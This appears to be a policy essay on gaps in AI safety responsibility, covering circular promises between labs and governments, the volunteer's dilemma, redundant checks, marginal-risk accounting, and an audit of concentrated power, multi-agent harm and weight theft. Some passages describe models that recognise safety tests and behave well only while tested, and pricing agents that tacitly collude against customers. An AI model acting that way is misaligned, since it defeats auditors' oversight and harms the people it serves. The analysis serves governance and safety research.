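There is a good case for not assigning research to a single owner. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, so it makes sense for many teams to try different ones. A good test of dangerous abilities helps every lab and regulator, whoever paid for it. Labs also have the best models, while universities and nonprofits are usually freer to publish bad news. Ziosi and colleagues mention David Hilbert's 1900 list of mathematical problems as a precedent for their own list. Hilbert didn't assign his problems to anyone, and mathematicians solved many of them.

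But nobody in 1900 was about to release a product whose safety depended on the answers. Labs are already releasing models under frameworks that assume researchers can test them well enough. More funding and better access would improve the chances of a breakthrough, but no researcher can guarantee one by a particular date.

But a lab or government can still take responsibility for what happens in the meantime. OpenAI's proposal does this in principle, because labs would have to stay below a limit until researchers reached the milestone. Anthropic's policy is weaker, because in a close race the company may continue even if nobody can show that its model has safe goals.

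## Why plans that each look sound can fail together

Even if every lab, government and research group did exactly what its plan promised, a serious risk could go unhandled because the promises can interact badly. This can happen in at least four ways. The worked examples below illustrate each one with invented numbers, which are not estimates of real risks.

### Promises that wait for each other

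A lab might promise to adopt an expensive safeguard one month after the government requires it of everyone, while the government promises to write that rule six months after a lab has shown that the safeguard works. Both promises are reasonable. The lab doesn't want to pay for something its rivals can skip, and the government doesn't want to turn an untested idea into law.

If the lab promises to act one month after the government's rule arrives, and the government promises to introduce the rule six months after the lab acts, each will wait for the other to go first. Both can keep their promises forever without the lab acting or the rule arriving.

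The circular dependency ends once either party takes a step that doesn't depend on the other. If the government commits to a rule by month 24 whatever the labs have shown, the lab acts in month 25. If the lab instead runs a successful trial at its own expense in month 3, the rule follows in month 9 and the full safeguard in month 10. The first step can be small, as long as it meets the other party's condition.

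Computer scientists face a similar problem when proving the correctness of a system whose parts each work only if the others do. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates it with two tiny programs. One keeps setting a variable c equal to d, the other keeps setting d equal to c, and both variables start at 0.

Suppose two programs each control one variable, and each guarantees that its variable will always be 0, provided the other variable is always 0. Both variables then stay at 0 forever. The first program to change its variable would break its guarantee, because the other variable would still have been 0 up to that point.

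Now suppose each program guarantees that its variable will eventually be 1, provided the other variable eventually is. Each program meets this conditional guarantee, since it would copy a 1 if the other variable ever became 1. But both variables stay at 0. Neither program violates its guarantee at any particular moment, which is why Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission". Tsay later developed proof rules that permit assumptions about what eventually happens, so circular reasoning of this kind is sometimes valid. But no sound rule could prove that these two programs' variables reach 1, because they never do.

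Conditional promises suit some parts of AI safety better than others, because labs that only copy one another preserve the situation they started in. If all labs start below an agreed training limit, and each promises not to exceed it as long as no other lab does, these promises can keep them all below it. But if each lab promises to improve its security once its rivals have improved theirs, they may all stay where they are. Labs that each offer to slow down when the others do are already racing, so the race continues.

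Even promises of restraint depend on a condition that companies meet less reliably than programs do. In Abadi and Lamport's formulation, each part must keep its guarantee at least one step longer than the others keep theirs. Training runs are hard to see from outside, and a lab that suspects a rival of secretly training past the limit might break its own promise without waiting for proof.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a registry that could expose circular promises, in which each actor's trigger depends on the other acting first. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for a common set of scenarios, and a public authority would look for gaps between them. Mengesha also suggests bonds that an actor would forfeit if it failed to act when its declared trigger was met. The authority's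 review would have to catch circular promises, because their triggers are never met and so no bond would be forfeited.

### Waiting for a volunteer

Some safety work helps everyone as soon as one actor has done it. If one lab pays for a good public test of dangerous abilities, the others can use it too, so each would prefer somebody else to pay. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) modelled this situation as a game and linked it to the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists Darley and Latané had described in 1968.

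In the game, n actors each decide whether to act without knowing what the others will do. Each actor who acts loses c. If at least one of them acts, everyone gets a benefit b, which is larger than c. If nobody acts, nobody gets anything.

Suppose every actor waits with the same probability, q. An actor that acts gets b − c for certain. An actor that waits gets b unless all the others wait too, which happens with probability q^(n−1), so its expected gain is b(1 − q^(n−1)). In equilibrium both options must have the same expected gain, since otherwise everyone would choose the better one. Setting the two gains equal gives q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), as in Diekmann (1993). The chance that all n actors wait is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

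| Number of actors | Chance that each one acts, if c/b = 0.5 | Chance that nobody acts, if c/b = 0.5 | Chance that nobody acts, if c/b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% | 3% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 8% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | Close to 50% | Close to 10% |

In the model, adding potential volunteers makes it more likely that nobody acts. It doesn't benefit the volunteers either, since each can still expect to gain only b − c, the same as if it did the work itself. Making the work easier helps much more than adding potential volunteers.

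Saeri and colleagues found that, for most AI risks, experts assigned primary responsibility both to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Each side can therefore point to another party that the experts also consider primarily responsible.

Laboratory evidence supports only half of the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that people do volunteer less often in larger groups, but that cases where nobody volunteers become rarer, whereas the theory predicts they become more common. They could explain this by adding random noise to people's choices in the model. Even a little noise has a large effect in a big group. If each of ten people had a 20% chance of acting for whatever reason, the chance that nobody acted would be only 11%. The rise from 25% to 46% in the table is therefore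 a poor forecast, although people are tempted to wait for others to act.

The model also fits labs and governments badly in one respect, because they have different powers, such as passing laws or retraining a lab's model. If only the government can do a job, it has nobody else to wait for. If the job needs both of them, one volunteer achieves nothing. Mengesha points to experiments on this second type of problem. They were based on climate change, and players had to invest enough between them to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold for catastrophe lay, even among those who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

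Even when either party could do the job alone, the formula gives strange answers if acting is a greater burden for one than the other. Suppose the burden equals 20% of the benefit for a government and 80% for a lab. To keep the lab indifferent between acting and waiting, the government must wait 80% of the time, while the lab waits only 20% of the time. The party with the lighter burden is then less likely to act. In reality, most people would expect the government to act, probably including the government itself. The volunteer's dilemma better describes several labs that could each publish the same test, or several countries that could each fund the same research institute.

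The dilemma disappears if everyone knows in advance whose job it is. The game has other equilibria in which one particular actor always acts and the rest always wait, but, as Diekmann notes, the actors usually can't reach them without coordinating. Once they have named a volunteer, it has good reason to act, because it gains more than it loses by acting and nobody else will step in. They don't need to name one if they decide in turn, can see what the others have done, and have enough time before the harm occurs, because the last actor will do the job if nobody else has.

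### Checks that weaken each other

Layered checks like those in the White House Accord can be very effective. If three independent checks each catch 90% of failures, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But suppose each checker relaxes because the other two are there, and catches only 60%. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, which is 64 times as many.

Three relaxed checkers are still better than one careful checker, who would miss 10% of problems, unless each of the three catches less than about 54%. The greater danger may be that everyone still believes the three together miss only 0.1% and takes risks that only such a low rate could justify.

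After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could reduce security in three ways. One guard might be working for the terrorists, guards might make less effort because they counted on their colleagues, and managers who felt safer might take on more dangerous work.

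*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) discusses NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that their number was part of the reason they missed the fault. The crash alone doesn't show that a smaller group would have found it.

Whether adding people helps depends on how much each person slackens, and there is little evidence about that. In Sagan's illustration, as Bunn (2004) describes it in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' chances of success are independent, two guards are 84% effective as a group, five are only 56% effective, and six are useless. But if each new guard reduces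 the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the group's effectiveness rises above 90% and never collapses. With a reduction of 5%, it approaches 100%. Bunn noted that nobody had published data showing which version was closest to the truth. He added that guards who feel hopelessly outnumbered may run away, so a larger force might make each of them more effective.

Shared weaknesses are probably more dangerous than slackness. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's arguments and found that infiltrators among the guards could make a larger force less secure. Slackness alone wasted effort but didn't make a larger force less secure, though it worsened the damage from infiltrators. The result for slackness partly reflects the model's assumption that no guard's effectiveness could fall below 55% of normal, which ruled out Sagan's collapse to zero.

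AI auditors could share a weakness even without an infiltrator. Suppose 5% of dangerous models recognise safety tests and behave well during them, and a company's internal team, outside auditor and board committee all rely on those tests. Together they will miss at least 5% of dangerous models however hard they work, about 50 times the rate found by multiplying their individual miss rates. This is a realistic worry because OpenAI's Astra model could often tell when it was being tested.

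The mechanism disappears if every checker works as hard as it would alone and relies on different evidence from the others. Using different evidence is easier to arrange. One checker could examine a model's internal workings while another studies records of its behaviour in ordinary use. Effort is harder to observe, but Bunn's remedy for nuclear sites would work quite well here too. American nuclear facilities already stage mock attacks with harmless weapons, and he suggested using the results to learn how the size of a guard force affects its performance. A lab could similarly plant a known fault in a model and count how many of its checkers found it.

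### Marginal risks that don't add up

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from other labs' models, is generally easier to measure than the total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that the increase in risk caused by AI is usually a better basis for thresholds than the total risk, at least for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks.

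Labs can each report accurately how much risk their own model adds and still leave most of the total risk unaccounted for. Suppose five labs offer interchangeable models, any of which could help a criminal carry out a serious attack. With all five available, the chance of an attack is 4%. With four it is 3.9%, because the criminal would almost always use another model. With none it is zero. Each lab can truthfully report that its model adds 0.1 percentage points. Those five figures total 0.5 points, so no lab accounts for the other 3.5, even though the risk would not exist without the labs.

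Each lab has calculated correctly that if it alone withdrew its model, the risk would fall by only 0.1 points. But if all five added safeguards that stopped the criminal, the risk would fall by the full 4 points. Marginal risk measures what a lab can achieve alone, so it is a bad guide to what labs should do together.

Readers of *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argued about whether this gap could be large. One thought that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another disagreed, and an example supports the objection. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2%. Removing one reduces it to 96%, so each developer's marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

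The gap between the total risk and the sum of the marginal shares nearly vanishes when the risks are small and independent. If each of the three developers instead has an independent 1% chance of losing control of its own model, the chance that at least one does is 2.97%, and the marginal shares add up to 2.94 percentage points. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable measure for accidents specific to one lab, but a very poor one for misuse of models that are close substitutes.

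The choice of baseline also creates a problem over time. A lab might compare its new model with a world without modern AI, or with the most dangerous models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used. Ziosi and colleagues report that some compare a model with the company's own previous one. When they do, each release raises the baseline for the next.

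Overall risk can grow exponentially if each release is allowed to increase the existing risk by a fixed percentage, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this could easily happen. At 10% per release, 20 releases would multiply the risk by 6.7. A fixed allowance of 0.1 points per release would add only 2 points over 20 releases, but it would still put no ceiling on the total risk.

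Marginal reasoning can also lead labs to weaken their safeguards. GovAI points out that a lab may wrongly conclude that matching a careless rival adds no risk. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people using unsafe models, so two careless labs do more damage than one. One company lowering its standards could prompt many others to do so at once, or standards could slip so gradually that nobody noticed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a version similar to the circular promises above, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

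Comparing every model with a world without AI would stop the baseline from rising, but it would count some of the risk more than once. If any one of the five models could raise the chance of an attack to 3% by itself, each lab would report 3 points and the total would be 15, nearly four times the real risk. This overlap is harmless if the figures are used to make each lab take precautions, but it would be unfair to divide the cost of damage that way. An equal division would assign each lab 0.8 points. However the shares are calculated, no risk goes unassigned if somebody is also responsible for the total. Anthropic's special procedure for marginal risk requires the company to disclose a high total, but doesn't make anyone responsible for reducing it.

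### The case for overlapping responsibility

Giving each risk a single owner is one possible solution to all four problems, but it may not be the best one. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying polycentric governance, in which several authorities overlap, and places where it worked better than a single central authority. Her work on fisheries, forests and irrigation won her a share of the 2009 Nobel prize in economics.

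In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom imagines a coast with several fisheries, where any policy change has a one in ten chance of failing. If one agency regulates the whole coast, a change has a one in ten chance of failing everywhere. If three independent authorities each regulate a part, the chance that all three fail at once is one in a thousand. They can also learn from each other's mistakes, which matters when nobody knows the right rules, as is largely the case in AI safety.

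But whether several authorities are safer than one depends on how far the harm from a failure spreads. If three authorities each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 27%. This is acceptable on a coast, because fish stocks in one bay can collapse while the others recover, and Ostrom limits her argument to systems that are "relatively separable". If one badly regulated lab could release something that harmed the whole world, three separate regulators would be more dangerous than one, with a 27% chance of disaster instead of 10%. Overlap helps against such a danger only if several authorities can each stop the same lab. The chance that all three fail is then one in a thousand, as long as their failures are independent.

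*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which applies Ostrom's ideas to AI, similarly favours international coordination on existential risks and basic rights, and more diversity where societies can safely experiment.

Ostrom's field evidence also helps answer Sagan. Larger farmer-run irrigation systems in the Philippines were more likely to employ guards, yet their farmers were also more likely to patrol their own canals (80% on the largest systems, 60% on the smallest). They evidently didn't leave the work to the guards, presumably because their own crops were at stake. A board committee that loses nothing when an AI model harms a stranger may be more willing to leave the work to others.

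Communication helps too. In laboratory experiments that Ostrom describes in *Beyond Markets and States*, letting people talk reduced overharvesting of a shared resource, contrary to what game theory predicted. Labs and governments talk, so the models of circular promises and missing volunteers may be too pessimistic. But in the field, talk worked alongside enforcement. Of 43 irrigation systems in one study, the seven that did not deliberately punish rule-breaking all performed poorly.

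A more recent model, in *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026), shows when several authorities might be necessary. In the model, people join groups to share a fixed cost and hand control to a leader, who can exploit them. Members can leave, which raises the cost for everyone who remains, including the leader. One departure raises each remaining member's share from a third of the cost to a half in a group of three, but barely changes it in a group of 30. The threat of leaving therefore restrains leaders only in fairly small groups. With the values the study used, groups had to have between three and seven members, so 30 people would need at least five leaders.

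That result doesn't guarantee good behaviour. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations with 30 AI agents each, several groups of suitable size formed in every one. Leaders still widely exploited their members and took nearly all the gains from cooperation, partly because they could replace those who left. The researchers also distinguish having several centres from having centres that behave differently. If an auditor and a regulator both relied on the same AI model to examine a lab, they might make the same mistake, so the second check would add very little.

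The threat of leaving can even reduce safety. A lab that hires its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one, so competition between auditors may reward leniency. The public would suffer from a failure but cannot leave. Overlapping responsibility is more robust than a single owner when each authority can act without waiting for the others, relies on its own evidence, and answers to somebody other than the company it checks.

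Decentralised systems are also easy to overlook. Ostrom describes how engineers from the Asian Development Bank recommended a large loan for a dam to irrigate Nepal's Chitwan valley. They had not noticed that farmers there already ran 85 irrigation systems, most of which worked well enough to produce three crops a year.

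## Which risks nobody's plan covers

Overlapping authorities protect people only from risks that at least one of them has noticed. A reader can find the others by comparing the plans with a list of risks. Researchers did several parts of this comparison in 2026. Some asked experts which risks are most severe, some counted how often official documents discuss each risk, and some graded particular plans or companies. Their results are more useful together, because how often documents mention a risk doesn't show how severe it is or whether anyone is responsible for addressing it.

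### What experts fear most

The survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds, read one another's anonymous reasons and can change their answers. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 types of AI risk, but experts rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

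The experts estimated how severe each risk would be over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. If organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, the average stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; environmental harm; inequality and unemployment; and concentration of power.

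The experts also rated how responsible various actors were for addressing each risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies on most risks. Members of the public, whom the experts considered among the most vulnerable, mostly received 2 or 3.

The probabilities may well be too high. Specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The financial threshold is also fairly easy to reach. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing.

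Experts could also picture different events under the same heading. On concentration of power, one participant wrote about dominant companies squeezing out new labs, while another imagined three companies selling the data they hold to a government for surveillance. The order of the top five risks also doesn't mean much, since their average severity ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

### What official documents discuss

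The MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) instead used a language model to classify the laws, regulations and standards in CSET's archive by how fully each one covers the same 24 risks. CSET reports that they compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents in a pilot, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an April 2026 update that covers more than 1,000.

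The documents most often cover the security of AI systems, failures of governance, reliability, privacy and transparency. The least covered risks are the welfare of AI systems, interactions among many AI agents, the devaluation of human effort, concentration of power and environmental harm.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that these results show broad patterns and are not precise measurements. Most of the documents are US federal ones, and the language model tends to count a risk as covered when a document contains only general language about governance. The researchers had not finished validating the classifications. Many of the documents are also not in force. Of those classed as binding law, 44% are enacted, 43% are defunct and 12% are still proposals, according to a newsletter's summary of the update, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

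*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) combines the two projects by comparing 684 US federal documents, dated January 2020 to 20 January 2026, with the expert survey. A document counts as covering a risk well only if it describes specific measures against that risk, typically in at least a paragraph. The paper mainly compares sectors of the economy, but its document counts can also be compared with the experts' probabilities for each risk.

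| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts | Federal documents that mention it | Documents that cover it well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 112 | 48 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 21 | 1 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% | 38 | 10 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 251 | 41 |
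| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | 91 | 25 |

Experts considered a catastrophe from concentration of power almost as likely as one from weapons and cyberattacks, but only one federal document covers concentration of power well, compared with 48 for weapons and cyberattacks. Multi-agent risks, which arise when many AI agents interact, get fewer mentions than concentration of power. Nine documents mention them, and only one of those covers them well. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from each of the 24 risks at 5% or more, even with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk.

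The comparison is rough, because the experts judged risks to the whole world and the documents come from one government. The archive also leaves out general laws that don't mention AI, such as competition law, which is probably the main legal defence against a company that gains too much power. The count ends before the June 2026 executive order and the White House Accord.

### Grades for plans and companies

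In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 prominent instruments, including laws, international declarations and labs' frameworks, against each of 29 risks. An instrument scored 0 if it did not mention the risk, 1 if it mentioned the risk but did nothing about it, 2 if it contained specific provisions, and 3 if it backed those provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. When Franklin grouped the risks into eight categories, only 2% of instrument-category pairs scored 3, nearly all of them in the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act.

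Labs' frameworks scored higher than the law on technical risks. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU's AI Act. But on economic risks, Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind's scored zero. Franklin argues that the frameworks are strong where safety helps labs keep selling their products, and weak where the labs are part of the problem, as with market concentration.

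Franklin assigned these scores alone, but published the reasoning behind them. The average is also a poor measure of gaps. A risk that one law dealt with fully and the other 20 instruments ignored would average only 0.14, even though someone might be responsible for it, while a risk that all 21 instruments mentioned but did nothing about would average 1. More worryingly, 11 of the 29 risks, including AI systems that deceive their overseers, had almost no coverage in any of the instruments.

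For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies from A to F, using 37 indicators in six areas. One area, existential safety, covers a company's strategy for the most extreme risks, its monitoring and control of its own AI, its technical safety research and its support for outside research. In this area, Anthropic and OpenAI got D+, Google DeepMind got D, and Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got F.

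The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the accord or Anthropic's delay in the autumn. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the published grades are averages. The institute also has a cause to promote, since it aims to reduce large-scale risks. The grades are best read as informed opinion, but strict marking alone would not easily explain six failing grades out of nine.

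The low grades matter because a lab's promise covers only its own models. Anthropic's controls on Claude do nothing to control a model from DeepSeek or Mistral. A reader who checks only whether any lab has promised to prevent loss of control will therefore miss the gap at every lab that hasn't.

In the panel's view, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek defer entirely to government guidance, which amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety. But China's rules on releasing models deal mainly with content, and its guidance on loss of control is not binding.

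### Why a mention is not ownership

For every risk Hung and colleagues examined, fewer than half of the documents that mention it cover it well. More documents mention security than any other risk, but only 73 of those 332 cover it well. Some documents tell agencies to draw up a roadmap for managing security weaknesses without saying how anyone would judge the result. Others call for several departments to coordinate without saying which should do what, so each can say it is taking part without having to explain a failure.

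The expert survey is similarly ambiguous, because developers and governments that share primary responsibility for a risk might have different jobs. One participant argued that holding regulators responsible for AI fraud is like holding judges responsible for crime. On this view, a regulator's job is to make sure somebody else addresses the risk.

This is a sensible division of labour, but the survey cannot show whether anyone has agreed to it, because Saeri and colleagues asked about responsibility without separating who should act from who can.

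More than a third of the federal documents mention competitive dynamics, the danger that a race leads developers to release unsafe systems. Yet the industry still has no common limit on the pace of development, and more documents deploring the race would increase the number of mentions without slowing any developer.

### An audit that anyone can repeat

Counting documents can suggest where to look for a gap. To find out whether there is one, a reader has to go through the work that a risk requires, step by step:

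1. Describe the harm precisely enough that people could agree on whether it had happened.
2. List the steps needed to control it.
3. For each step, find the words in which an actor promises to take it. Advice to others doesn't count, and a promise that depends on somebody else acting first counts only as conditional.
4. Write down who has the means to take the step, such as technical access, legal powers or secret intelligence.
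5. Write down who has to answer to somebody else if the step fails.

An empty cell in the resulting table is a gap. So is a case where every cell is full but the actor that made the promise lacks the means to keep it, or the actor with the means has promised nothing. The number of gaps means little, because anyone can raise it by dividing a step in two, but their positions show whether a risk lacks a promise, the means or an answerable actor.

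The tables below show the results of this audit for three risks. It covers Anthropic's policy, the White House Accord, the June executive order, the American state laws, the EU's rules and OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, as they stood in early December 2026. "None found" does not rule out a promise in an ordinary law, a contract or a secret programme.

### Concentration of power

A small group in a company or government could use AI to gain power that nobody else can check. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes one route to this, in which only one or a few actors have access to the most advanced AI. That could happen gradually, as a lab or country builds on a small lead, or very fast.

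| Step | Promise | Means | Who answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice when one group is pulling far ahead | None found for the industry as a whole; some labs report on their own models | Each lab for its own models; CAISI for several labs, if they consent | Nobody |
| Stop insiders from secretly using or altering a model | Anthropic plans to log critical development work and search the logs with AI | Each lab | Anthropic, which grades itself |
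| Keep access to the most capable models from narrowing to a few | None found | Legislatures and competition authorities | Companies that break competition law |
| Stop officials from using AI to escape legal limits | Anthropic restricts domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | Courts, legislatures, and labs that can see how officials use their models | Officials, under ordinary law |

The step on insiders comes closest to being someone's responsibility. But logging is less than Anthropic recommends for the industry as a whole. The people who would have to act on an alarming log also work for the company, and they may report to the most dangerous insider.

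According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI to become the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement. Such an institution might be able to detect a runaway lead, in which one lab's AI improves itself much faster than its rivals' AI. But OpenAI cannot create this institution itself, and its proposal to Congress does not commit anyone to do the work.

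Keeping access broad can conflict with other safety measures. In June, the White House pressed OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few vetted organisations. This may have reduced the risk of misuse, but it also gave those organisations an advantage over everybody else. Such a restriction can be right for a few weeks, but if it became permanent, somebody would need to decide who gets access and be accountable for any favouritism. None of these plans assigns anyone that responsibility.

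OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* calls for "democratic processes" to make important choices about frontier AI. This is a reasonable safeguard against a company with too much power, but a weaker one against a government that uses AI to weaken those processes, because the same government is responsible for protecting them.

Labs could in principle refuse to help such a government. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. It also reports that when an interviewer pressed Amodei about the company's possible role in a military strike, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. A lab that cannot see how a customer uses its model is unlikely to notice when the customer breaks its terms.

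### Harm from many interacting agents

Multi-agent risks include collusion and conflict between agents, and failures that spread from one agent to another. In this audit, the harm is serious damage from interactions among agents built or run by different organisations, which can occur even if every agent passes its own tests.

| Step | Promise | Means | Who answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
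| Test how agents from different developers behave together | None found; labs test their own models | No lab alone; a shared testing centre could do it | Nobody |
| Make agents identify who is running them | No binding promise found | Labs, and cloud and network providers | Nobody |
| Watch for harmful patterns that cross company boundaries | None found; Anthropic monitors agents on its internal platform | Cloud and network providers, each for part of the traffic | Nobody |
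| Compensate people for harm that no single agent caused | None found | Legislatures and courts | Unclear |

The accord declares each company responsible for "its own technology." This works well when one company's technology does the damage by itself, but it can miss damage that comes from different companies' technologies interacting. Suppose two shops set their prices with agents from different labs. Each agent learns that the other will match any price cut, so both keep prices high and customers pay more. Neither agent has hacked anything or disobeyed its owner, and both labs can truthfully say that their technology passed its tests.

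More testing by each lab would not solve this, because no lab controls the whole mix of agents. Ten widely used agents can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, not counting the many copies of each agent. A shared testing centre could try the most common combinations, but it would need funding and access to every developer's agents.

Cloud and network companies may be better placed than labs to spot problems between AI agents. One participant in the expert survey suggested that infrastructure providers should make sure sensitive messages between agents carry proof of who sent them. But the experts generally gave these companies comparatively little responsibility for AI risks and considered them the least vulnerable to harm. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed about whether infrastructure providers should be responsible for multi-agent risks in particular. This disagreement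 is mostly about who should be blamed in a long supply chain, so more data would not settle it.

The law on AI agents is also immature. Hung and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what contractual obligations agents have and who is accountable when they cause harm. Franklin found that autonomous agents did not fit properly into any of the 29 risks, and that no existing instrument coherently addressed models acting in the world unsupervised.

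Researchers have begun to treat systems of collaborating agents as part of frontier safety. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes them in its definition of frontier AI. That helps draw attention to the problem, but it doesn't make any company responsible for monitoring how agents interact.

### Theft of model weights by a state

Whoever steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's monitoring and can try to train away its refusals. This risk has much better coverage on paper. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and lists security for model weights as a shared element. Many federal documents also cover AI security, but that category includes leaks of personal data and attacks that manipulate a model, so the number of documents overstates the attention to theft.

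| Step | Promise | Means | Who answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out criminals and less capable states | Labs, in their frameworks | Labs | Labs, to the EU's regulators, and in California if they break their own frameworks |
| Keep out the most capable states | Anthropic promises ambitious research projects but not the result | Probably labs and national security agencies together | Nobody for the joint result |
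| Warn labs about particular attacks | None found | Intelligence agencies | Agencies, to their own overseers |
| Deter or punish the thief | None found that is specific to model weights | Governments | Governments, to legislators and voters |

Responsibility for protecting against ordinary thieves is almost fully assigned. Labs have promised to do it and know how, and a regulator can penalise at least some failures.

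Two leading labs have said openly that they need the government's help to deliver the promised protection against the most capable states. Anthropic concedes that it could not provide the strongest protection alone. OpenAI's blueprint says that the federal government has "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and secure computing environments.

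The accord doesn't contain the matching promise, since it leaves its controls to the companies. The review under the June order is about models' ability to hack other people's computers, and it could be done without protecting the computer that holds the model.

The evidence for this gap is the weakest of the three, because much of the relevant work would be secret. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that their archive may be missing classified national security documents. Intelligence agencies may already be warning labs about foreign hackers regularly. Even so, a lab cannot safely base a public commitment on help the government has never publicly promised, and voters cannot judge whether that help is adequate.

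The audit shows that different gaps need different kinds of work. Theft needs an agreement between parties that already know what each can contribute, which could be fairly quick to arrange. For multi-agent harm, somebody first has to work out what the tests and duties should be. A member of Congress who only counted documents would miss this difference, and would probably worry least about theft and most about agents or concentrated power.

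### When leaving a risk out is reasonable

A defender of the plans could reply that many omissions are deliberate and harmless. A framework for catastrophic risk doesn't need a chapter on copyright, and a document that tries to cover every risk may cover them all poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most labs' frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, while only a minority address risks such as large-scale discrimination. Other laws deal with discrimination, and labs may be right to focus on the dangers they understand better than anyone else.

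Existing law fills some of the apparent gaps. Hung and colleagues found that experts considered finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet in every broad category of risk, fewer than 30% of the federal documents mention finance. But banks already have regulators, and rules against fraud apply whether or not the fraudster uses AI. Sometimes an omission is desirable. A lab that wrote its own rules on market concentration would have a conflict of interest, so it is better to leave them to a competition authority.

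A company should explain why its safety plan leaves out a risk, even when the omission is reasonable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies partly on whether they do so. To justify an exclusion, a company can cite a scientific consensus, a published analysis of how the harm could come about, or confirmation by named outside experts. One provider scored only 10% on this measure because it left out loss of control and automated AI research without explanation, even though it had stated in its framework that it needed to consider speculative risks.

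Giving a reason for leaving a risk out of a plan is not enough, because someone else also has to cover it. Competition authorities cover part of the risk of concentration of power. They can act against a company that abuses its dominance, although one participant in the expert survey warned that they move slowly. But competition law was not designed to detect an executive who secretly alters a model, or to stop an official from using AI to avoid the courts, so a lab that leaves those steps out of its plan can't count on a competition authority to cover them.

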